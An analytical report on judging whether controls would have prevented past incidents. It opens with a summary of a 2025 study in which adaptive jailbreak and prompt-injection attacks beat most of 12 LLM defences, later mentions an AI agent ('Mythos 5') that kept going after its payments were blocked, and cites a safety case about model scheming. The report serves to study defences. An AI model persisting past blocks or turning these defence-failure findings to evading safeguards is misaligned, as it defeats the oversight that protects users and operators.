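### The 2025 retest of defences for language models

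*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on language models repeated the earlier mistake by testing defences against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else.

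The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure and added some tests of their own. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed from three families of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They did not tightly limit computing power, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring program.

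| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% in a static test) |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% in a static test) |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
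| A check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The other two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, failed in every case the team tried. Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The tasks differed between defences, so the figures do not show which defence is best.

In the two MELON results, attackers who did not know how the control works had a success rate only 19 percentage points lower than those who did. An attacker who can try repeatedly and see what happens may not need to know the design. This is relevant to a common objection to this kind of test, that real attackers would not have that knowledge.

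People also did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69 percent of a selection of scenarios, while at least one human participant succeeded in every one. That gap has probably narrowed since 2025, because AI systems have become much better at finding security flaws. Either way, a control that has resisted only automated attacks from a standard toolkit has not been tested against the strongest attackers available.

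A success rate of 95 percent here is the share of cases in which the attacker eventually found something that worked. A single attempt may be much less likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. With ten attempts, it is just under 10 percent. The same control would therefore look useless in a competition with hundreds of participants, but quite good against a thief whom the company locks out after ten failures.

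Nasr and colleagues say they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. They accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but would not rely on detectors alone. Their results refute the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker with plenty of time, but an incident reviewer can't infer from them how likely a particular attacker was to get through in one night.

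### The rules for a fair test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for testing defences against adversarial examples. Three of these rules also apply to other kinds of controls.

Whoever makes the claim should state a *threat model*, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For the login check, the threat model might describe a thief who wants customer data, has bought one valid password, knows that the company uses phone codes, and has a week and a few thousand dollars but cannot bribe staff. A tester who gets in by bribing an engineer has shown that the claim covers less than a customer might assume, but has not refuted it, because the company never said the check would stop bribery.

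Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the control works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a cryptographer who published it in 1883. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by using the system. The download size that sets off an alarm does not meet the second condition, because a thief can find it by copying a little more each night.

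The remaining rule is to make a serious effort to break the control. Carlini and colleagues write that people who have spent months building a defence readily believe that it works, and need to switch to trying as hard as they can to show that it doesn't. Passing a static test is "necessary but not sufficient". Random testing is no substitute for trying to break the control. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker looks for the failing case on purpose.

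Athalye and colleagues say that an attack counts as adaptive only if the attacker designs it after the defenders have finished the control, so any later change to the control calls for a new attack. They also say that testers should score the control against the best attack for each case. Suppose two attacks each fool a program on half of the images, but on opposite halves. A table that lists the attacks separately shows 50 percent accuracy against each, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image reduces accuracy to zero.

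Even a good adaptive test cannot prove that a control is secure. As Athalye's team point out, an attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to rule out all of them. A test can show at most that capable people with stated resources tried to break the control and failed.

These researchers had future attackers in mind, but the reviewer of a past incident is asking what this particular thief would have done, and the thief may never have heard of the check. The reviewer should therefore assume the thief had only the knowledge the records suggest, plus anything the thief would have learned from being blocked. When the company puts the same control into a safety case, it should assume an informed attacker, because it may have announced the control by then. The two answers can differ widely, and the one for the past incident will usually be more favourable to the control.

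### Metal detectors and the move to other attacks

Attackers changed course long before language models existed. In early 1973, US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell sharply. According to *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), the economist William Landes estimated that without the screening there would have been between 41 and 67 additional hijackings from 1973 to 1976, compared with the 11 that took place. On those figures, screening and the higher risk of arrest that came with it prevented about 80 to 85 percent of the hijackings that would otherwise have happened.

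That calculation covers only hijackings. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to study several kinds of international terrorist attack together. After airports installed the detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies reduced attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages, but assassinations increased in the long run.

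Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, tried to add up the effects. They searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven with even moderately rigorous evaluations of a policy. The table shows the pooled estimates for airport screening, in events per period (usually three months).

| Type of event | Average change after screening | 95 percent confidence interval |
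|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All findings together | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

The overall change is not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that screening achieved nothing. The interval includes a worthwhile reduction as well as a small increase. Many of the pooled findings come from the same data, so they are not independent, and they cover different outcomes. Lum's team offers the averages only as an illustration.

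Whether a control appears to have worked depends on which outcome is measured. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings but reports no significant effect on attacks overall. A claim that metal detectors prevent hijackings is therefore well supported, while a broader claim that they prevent terrorism is poorly supported.

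Attackers also differed in what they wanted. Many hijackers in those years wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, and an assassination would have done little to get them either. Dugan and colleagues analysed about 800 hijacking attempts and separated those with political or similar demands, which they classed as terrorist, from the rest. After the measures of early 1973, the rate of new non-terrorist attempts fell significantly, by about 63 percent when their coefficient is converted to a percentage. The rate of terrorist attempts did not fall significantly.

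For terrorists, the measures' estimated effect is a fall of about 47 percent, but with only 123 cases the data are compatible with anything from a 77 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. The results for terrorists and ordinary hijackers do not differ significantly, and Dugan's team call the support for a difference weak, so the study does not establish that the measures deterred only ordinary hijackers. The team also could not separate the effect of the detectors from that of other measures introduced in the same weeks.

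Attackers eventually adapted to the detectors as well. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes a new run of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers had found weapons that the detectors missed. It concludes that defenders have to keep updating such barriers. Still, the detectors had greatly reduced hijackings for about five years, a real but temporary benefit.

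### When crime does not move

Studies of ordinary crime show that attackers don't always switch to something equally harmful, so a single control can still be worth installing. Criminologists call the movement of crime to another place, time, target or method *displacement*. They call the opposite effect, in which crime also falls where nobody took measures, *diffusion of benefits*. It can happen because offenders don't know exactly how far a measure extends.

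Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, such as better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved.

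According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which explains the data behind these percentages, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the studies had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred, and most did not allow the reviewers to compare how much crime was displaced with how much was prevented. Researchers also find displacement only where they look for it, so a study that counts burglaries in neighbouring streets will miss burglars who switch to fraud.

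The results also apply better to some attackers than to others. A burglar who tries doors until one opens is more like the thief with 500 passwords than the spy who wants one database. It would be a mistake to use the 26 percent figure to predict how a spy or a persistent AI agent would respond, or to use the retests of language-model defences, in which attackers had large budgets and no fear of arrest, to predict what a casual thief would do.

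### What cost and delay are worth

A control can be valuable even if an attacker could get round it, because getting round it takes time, money and risk. Dugan and colleagues express this as a simple rule. If *p* is the attacker's chance of success, an attack is worthwhile when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost

where the cost is what the attacker suffers on failing, such as prison. They estimate that the probability of success for hijackings of flights from US airports fell from 0.30 to 0.05 after the 1973 measures. Before, a hijacking was worthwhile if the benefit was more than 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 times the cost. Afterwards, the benefit had to be 19 times the cost. People with modest aims would drop out, while someone who valued the goal enormously would go ahead or look for a better method.

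The rule fits AI agents less well. An agent that faces no penalty for failing loses almost nothing by trying, so even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Engineers can change that by limiting the number of attempts, or by stopping the whole task after the first serious violation.

A replacement attack may also do more or less harm than the original. If a share *d* of the incidents that a control stops reappear by another route, and each replacement does *h* times as much harm, the control keeps a share 1 − *dh* of its apparent benefit. Suppose that 40 percent of blocked thieves find another way in but copy only half as much data. The login check then keeps 80 percent of its benefit. If 70 percent find another way in and do one and a half times the damage, the company would have been slightly better off without the check. The second case is plausible, since Bandyopadhyay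 and Sandler note that the kidnappings to which terrorists mainly switched in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did.

### Estimating the chance that no other route led to the harm

Reviewers often leave out N because it seems unknowable. They can estimate it roughly by asking whether the attacker would have kept going and, if so, what else would have worked. Let *g* be the probability that the attacker gives up or goes elsewhere after being blocked, and let *s* be the probability that a given alternative route works for an attacker who continues. With several routes,

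N = *g* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

The reviewer first lists the routes to the same harm that were open at the time from the position the attacker had reached. The list should draw on several sources, such as known weaknesses, incidents at similar organisations and the ideas of security testers. It should leave out routes that opened later, and it should cover the whole period of the claim. For the password theft, the claim was that nobody would have stolen the database in the following 30 days, which is long enough for the thief to make more than one attempt.

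For each route, the reviewer notes what it would have cost the attacker and whether another control covered it. In the invented case, the list might look like this:

| Route | Cost to the thief | Other controls in the way | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade the help desk to remove the phone code | One call, with some risk of exposure | Staff ask for an employee number | 0.2–0.4 |
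| Buy the password of an account exempt from the check | A second purchase | An alarm that nobody reads at night | 0.2–0.5 |
| Break in through an unpatched server | Days of skilled work | A firewall that covers most servers | 0.05–0.15 |
| Something nobody has listed | Unknown | Unknown | 0.05–0.2 |

The last row is there because attackers regularly use routes that nobody had considered, and leaving it out would imply that the list is complete.

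The column on other controls is worth testing separately where possible. For instance, the text-only guardrails that Zhang and colleagues tested did not protect against attacks through images.

The incident record often contains evidence about *g*, because it may show how the attacker dealt with earlier obstacles. For example, it may show that a thief tried one password and left, or that the thief returned on five nights. Mythos 5 carried on after its payments failed, so a reviewer of that incident would have little reason to assume that one more obstacle would have made it stop.

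Suppose the thief was an opportunist, with *g* between 0.5 and 0.8. The chance that every alternative route fails is about 0.58 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95) if all the routes are at the favourable end of their ranges, and about 0.20 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.8) if they are all at the unfavourable end. N then lies between 0.60 and 0.92. If the thief wanted this particular database, *g* might be between 0 and 0.2, which puts N between 0.20 and 0.66.

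For a login check that blocks automatically, the other three conditions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95. The same check at the same company would therefore have had a 49 to 74 percent chance of preventing the theft if the attacker was the opportunist, and a 17 to 54 percent chance if it was the determined thief. A reviewer who only replayed the login records, and assumed that the check was running and the block would have held, would report 95 percent for both.

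The formula treats the routes as independent, which they rarely are. A thief who is good at deceiving a help desk may also be good at other things, so the routes tend to succeed or fail together. This raises the chance that all of them fail. In the extreme case, where the most promising route works whenever any of them does, the chance that all fail is 0.5 rather than 0.20 at the unfavourable end of the range. Reviewers who suspect that the routes are strongly connected can calculate both figures and report the wider range.

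A company can narrow the range by hiring testers, giving them the stolen password and the request for a code, and seeing how many reach the database. The testers should have about as much time and money as the thief had, because unlimited attempts would make N look too low. If three of ten testers succeed, the chance that a thief who keeps going fails is about 70 percent, though with so few testers the true figure could be from about 35 to 93 percent. For an incident caused by an AI agent, re-enacting it hundreds of times gives a much narrower range for that agent in that test environment.

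## Comparing backward-looking estimates with later results

When an organisation adopts a control after someone has estimated how many past incidents it would have prevented, researchers can measure the results and see how well the estimate holds for new incidents of the same kind. This comparison is possible for breast-cancer screening, US surveillance of phone records and driverless cars.

### Cancers that AI might have caught

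*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many interval cancers, which appear between screening appointments, AI could have caught earlier. The researchers ran a commercial AI system on the old mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who later had an interval cancer. The system scores each examination from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of all screening examinations get the top score.

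The system gave the top score to 143 of the 429 examinations (33 percent), but it would not necessarily have caught a third of the cancers. The score covers the whole examination, so a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast can raise it. Even a radiologist who looks at the right place may see nothing to act on. Lång and colleagues therefore counted only the 83 cancers (19 percent) that the system had marked in the right place and that two radiologists could see on the old image.

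Two Norwegian studies allow a similar count for 305 interval cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports how many had the top score, and *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* describes a closer review of all but two of the top-scoring cancers.

| Interval cancers that met each condition and those above it | Southern Sweden (429) | Norway (305) |
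|---|---|---|
| The AI system gave the examination its top score | 143 (33%) | 122 (40%) |
| It marked the right place | – | 93 (30%) |
| Radiologists could see some sign on the old image | 83 (19%) | 56 (18%) |
| Radiologists judged that the original readers had missed the cancer | – | 13 (4%) |

The Norwegian estimate falls from 40 to 4 percent without any change in the AI system or the images.

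Limiting false alarms also lowers the estimate. Calling back every woman with a top score would mean calling back about 10 percent of those screened, whereas the Swedish programme called back about 3 percent. Lång and colleagues' estimate fell from 19 percent of interval cancers to 11 percent with a cut-off that called back 4 percent of women, and to 5 percent with one that called back 1 percent. They called the estimate theoretical and noted that their informed review could have inflated the number of "missed" cancers.

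### What the Swedish trial found

A randomised trial called MASAI then tested AI during actual screening. The trial used Transpara, the same product that Lång and colleagues had studied, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the difference is not statistically significant.

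The estimate seems to have been fairly accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an interim analysis in which radiologists called back 2.2 percent of women when using AI and 2.0 percent without it. The fairest comparison is therefore with the estimates of 5 percent for a 1 percent cut-off and 11 percent for a 4 percent cut-off.

But the trial was unlikely to contradict any of these figures. Its result is compatible with a 19 percent reduction and with no reduction. A trial would need about eleven times as many women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of 12 percent. The researchers had designed MASAI to check that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 percent, and the result met that criterion.

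The trial also tested a different control from the one in the estimate. Lång and colleagues looked for cancers that AI could have added to the findings of two radiologists. In MASAI, AI marked suspicious areas and also sent examinations with low and intermediate scores to one radiologist instead of two, which cut the reading work by 44 percent. AI may have helped radiologists find some cancers while the loss of a second reader caused them to miss others, and the trial shows only the net effect.

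A test on old images also can't reliably show how radiologists will respond to AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists reread 758 screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer.

| Setting | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
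| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |

In the experiment, radiologists caught fewer cancers with AI than without it, whereas in MASAI the group with AI support caught more. One likely reason is that seeing so many cancers in the experiment made radiologists much quicker to suspect one, and using AI then led them to drop some correct suspicions as well as many false ones.

### Why sensitivity rose more than interval cancers fell

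Gommers and colleagues also report that *sensitivity* was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers that screening found, divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts of interval cancers, from which the other numbers can be estimated.

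| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared during the two years of follow-up. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours at the start, so unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers would not have been detected in those two years without AI. A later screening might have found them, or they might never have caused symptoms. Early treatment helps some of these women, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

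Every extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whichever kind it is. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if no interval cancers had been prevented.

A claim that AI would have caught a share of past interval cancers is a claim about the interval cancer rate, so the relevant comparison is the 12 percent lower rate in the trial. Citing the rise in sensitivity instead substitutes a different measure. Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", which was true of the women in the trial, but the trial did not establish it for AI-supported screening in general.

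### Phone records and the 9/11 hijacker

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Medine (2014) explains in *Statement of David Medine* that the records gave the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what people said. Analysts could start from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, look up every number in contact with it, and follow the links up to three steps out.

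Officials defended the programme by claiming that it would have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 9/11 hijackers, and prevented the attacks. The NSA had intercepted calls between al-Mihdhar and an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen but did not realise that he was in San Diego. Just Security's *Privacy Board Debunks Purported Justification for NSA's Phone-Records Dragnet* describes the argument that bulk records would have revealed the San Diego number, the NSA would have told the FBI, and the FBI would have arrested al-Mihdhar, identified the other hijackers and foiled the plot. The NSA's director and a federal judge relied on versions of this argument. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014) attributes the claim to officials "from Obama on down".

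The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that Medine chaired, examined the claim in January 2014. The board agreed that phone records could have located al-Mihdhar, but pointed out that the NSA already knew the safe house's number. The government could have used existing legal powers to ask phone companies for records of calls to and from that number. Bulk collection would therefore have added little to powers that the government already had but did not use.

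The later steps in the argument are weaker still. By early 2000 the CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, but did not tell the FBI what it knew or put him on a watchlist. In San Diego he lived with a long-time FBI informant. He left the country in June 2000 and re-entered in 2001, and the agencies had four apparent opportunities that year to renew the search. The board blamed the failure mainly on poor information sharing. The claim focused on whether the control would have flagged the activity (D) and rested on the assumption that someone would have acted in time (A), the step at which the existing system had failed.

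The board also reviewed the programme's results in use and identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case, the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack.

The programme could have had some value and still produced this record. If there were ten plots it might have exposed, and it had a 10 percent chance with each, the chance of no successes would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. But a control that would almost certainly have exposed the 9/11 plot should have had some successes in more than a decade. Terrorists adapting to the programme can't explain the lack of successes, because it stayed secret until June 2013, although some may have avoided phones for other reasons.

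Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis, and the Just Security article is by a lawyer who was suing to stop the programme. Neither fact affects the simplest objection to the claim, which is that the NSA already had the number.

### Fatal crashes with the driver replaced

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published one of the most thorough backward-looking estimates. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It left out crashes if the records were missing, the road was too fast for Waymo's service at the time, or no ordinary car was involved. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them.

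The researchers then put Waymo's software in place of one human driver at a time. They started each simulation well before the danger appeared and timed it so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other driver took no evasive action. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result. The simulations therefore did not reproduce the original events exactly.

The final set had 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. The software avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions (82 percent) and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

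A year earlier, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, had reached a much lower figure. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how researchers sorted the causes of more than 5,000 crashes into categories. Perception errors alone accounted for 23 percent, and drivers who were drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated for 10 percent. The researchers assumed that self-driving cars would prevent only these crashes, about a third of the total.

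A consortium of self-driving companies and researchers immediately objected to that assumption. In Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020), it said that it was wrong to credit automated cars with avoiding only these two kinds of error. However, IIHS's estimate of a third applied if automated cars took the same risks as people. They could prevent more crashes if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

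### What happened on the road

Results from real driving have so far been closer to Waymo's estimate. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death.

IIHS's independent check of Waymo's record, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent, ranging from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

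The pattern across crash types is a more demanding test than the totals. The table compares the 2021 simulation, with both driver roles combined, to Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Waymo injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 53 of 57 | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 2 | 72 | −97% |
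| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The software did worst in front-to-rear crashes in the simulation, and Waymo has also reduced those crashes the least on the road. The perfect scores were not repeated on the road, but the samples were always too small to rule out some failures. A control that avoids 16 of 16 pedestrian crashes could still miss up to 17 percent of them, at 95 percent confidence. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a case in which a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked from about 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries.

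*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers without using mileage figures. Its results are consistent with the crash rates in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

Another weakness is that few of the cars in the Chandler crashes had automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims help address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of newer cars with modern safety aids. So Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from a comparison with old cars.

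### Did the driving estimate really hold up?

The percentages match well, but the simulation was about fatal crashes, and nobody has yet tested it on those. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that showing a statistically significant effect on deaths would take more than 10 billion miles of driving. Waymo has driven less than 3 percent of that.

The two figures also measure different things. The simulation measures how often the software avoids a crash in situations where people crashed. A crash rate also includes crashes that the software causes in situations where a person would not have crashed. Scanlon and colleagues say their method cannot find these. Waymo could have avoided every crash in the simulation and still had a worse record than people. Waymo's later record on the road showed that new kinds of crash did not cancel the benefit, which the simulation had not established.

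Waymo has also changed its software since February 2021. If the simulation overstated the old version's performance, later improvements could have hidden the error. The pattern across crash types is partly common sense, since software can do little for a car that is rear-ended while waiting at a red light.

Selection is another problem. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, and an equally careful simulation by such a company might have matched its later results less closely.

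Even with those limits, Waymo's estimate is the best of the three. It correctly indicated a large reduction and the type of crash that would persist, and an independent group confirmed the reduction for injury crashes. The IIHS estimate shows backward-looking estimates can also be too low. Its method resembled mapping, and the result depended almost entirely on which kinds of crash the researchers assumed the cars would avoid.

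### What separates the better estimates from the worse ones

Four features help to explain the results.

| Feature | AI in mammography | Phone records | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical mechanism connects the control to the outcome | Partly | No | Yes |
| The hazard does not adapt | Yes | No | Mostly |
| The response needs no human | No | No | Yes |
| Somebody had measured the false alarms | Yes | Not as part of the claim | Partly, in road tests |
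| How the estimate fared | Compatible with a weak test | Badly | Well for injury crashes |

When a control works through a physical mechanism, engineers can calculate what would have happened instead of imagining it. For example, a car that stops at a red light is not in the junction when the cross traffic arrives. The mechanism also shows the control's limits. In Lång and colleagues' study, 61 percent of the interval cancers were invisible on the old mammogram even to radiologists who knew of the cancer, so closer reading of those images could not have caught them. After its first step, the phone-records claim had no physical mechanism behind it and relied on several agencies each deciding to do something that they had in fact failed to do.

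When a hazard does not adapt, as with a tumour, there is less doubt about whether the harm would have happened by another route (N). Other drivers may respond a little to driverless cars, for instance by misjudging what the cars will do, but few try to crash into them.

There is much less uncertainty about timely action (A) when a control can respond without a human. Waymo's software brakes by itself, so the simulation could include its response. An AI mark on a mammogram can prevent harm only if a radiologist calls the woman back and further tests find the cancer.

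The false-alarm rate shows whether anyone could use the control at the setting that produced the impressive result. In mammography, the estimate fell from 19 percent to between 5 and 11 percent at realistic cut-offs. For a self-driving car, a false alarm is needless braking. A simulation made up entirely of crashes cannot reveal this, so the evidence comes from driving on real roads, where a car that brakes needlessly is likely to be hit from behind. Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes have fallen by about half.

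Three cases cannot show how much each feature matters. Driverless cars have nearly all of the features and phone records have none, so any one feature could explain the difference between the two. Someone who picks the features after seeing the results has also fitted them to the cases, much as an engineer might fit a detection rule to a known theft. Independent support for the features includes the retests in which adaptive attackers defeated nearly every defence. One exception is airport metal detectors, which greatly reduced hijackings for about five years even though hijackers could adapt.

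### Using past cases to discount a new claim

A *reference class* is a group of similar past cases with known results. A reviewer uses it by checking how estimates for similar controls turned out and adjusting the new estimate accordingly. This guards against the common error of focusing so closely on the details of one incident that the reviewer ignores how often similar estimates have been wrong.

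The three cases show why multiplying new claims by the average ratio of later result to estimate does not yet work as a correction.

| Estimate | Later result | Result ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives 33% of interval cancers its top score | 12% fewer interval cancers | 0.4 |
| AI could catch 19% of them | 12% fewer | 0.6 |
| AI could catch 5% at a strict cut-off | 12% fewer | 2.6 |
| Phone records would have exposed the plot | No known plot exposed | 0 |
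| Waymo avoids 82% of crashes that others start | 82% fewer injury crashes | 1.0 |
| Waymo avoids 100% of crashes that the replaced driver started | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | 0.7 |
| Self-driving cars prevent a third of crashes | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | 2.1 |

One mammography study yields values from 0.4 to 2.6, depending on which of its figures is used as the estimate. The trial's uncertainty widens that range to include values below zero. The driving results depend just as much on the choice of outcome.

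Choosing one row per case doesn't solve the problem. Taking 0.6 for mammography, 0 for phone records and 1.0 for driving gives an average of about 0.5. If these were three random cases from a large group, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average would run from about −0.7 to 1.8, which includes both a control that does harm and one that works much better than its supporters claim. The cases also aren't random. People remember them because the claims were prominent and somebody measured the results, while most controls that a review recommends never get a proper follow-up.

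A fixed discount can also correct for the same error twice. Suppose a reviewer of the password theft has already lowered the estimate for a login alert from 95 to 26 percent to allow for exemptions, slow responses and other routes. Halving that figure because controls usually turn out half as effective as claimed would lower it a second time for the same omissions.

Past cases are more useful when the reviewer compares them condition by condition:

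1. **Choose the comparison before calculating.** The reviewer picks cases that share the features that matter, such as a human response or an attacker who adapts, and includes those that went well. The login alert resembles AI in mammography because somebody has to act on it. It resembles phone records because the information may reach people who do nothing with it.
2. **Find where each estimate went wrong.** The Norwegian figures fell most when radiologists had to see something they would act on, and the phone-records claim failed at the same kind of step. That is a reason to test whether analysts would act on the alert before spending more on its ability to recognise new laptops.
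3. **Widen the range before moving the middle.** If the comparison reveals a condition that the estimate left out, the reviewer adds it. If it shows only that similar estimates have missed in both directions, the honest change is a wider range.

An organisation could keep its own record to estimate how much to discount claims that a control would have prevented an incident. With each claim, the reviewer would write down a checkable prediction, such as an 80 percent chance that hired testers with the attacker's resources will fail to get past the control. Suppose the testers fail ten times after 20 such predictions. The controls held in 50 percent of cases instead of 80, a ratio of about 0.6. Even with 20 independent tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.34 to 0.91, and the ratio applies only to similar controls, reviewers and testers.

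## Standards for these claims in an AI safety case

A prevention claim in a safety case has to persuade people who cannot inspect the company's logs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

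The developer starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting, such as "this model is safe for our staff to use". The developer then argues for that claim by breaking it into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results.

Google DeepMind published a case of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument. DeepMind's main claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argues that a model would need two abilities to do so, stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short.

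A *defeater* is a specific reason why a step in such an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose a company claims that its login check stops thieves with bought passwords. A thief who got past the same check elsewhere would be a rebutting defeater. If engineers tuned the check on the only theft they tested, that would be an undercutting defeater. All four sources of inflation in prevention claims are undercutting defeaters, because they weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false.

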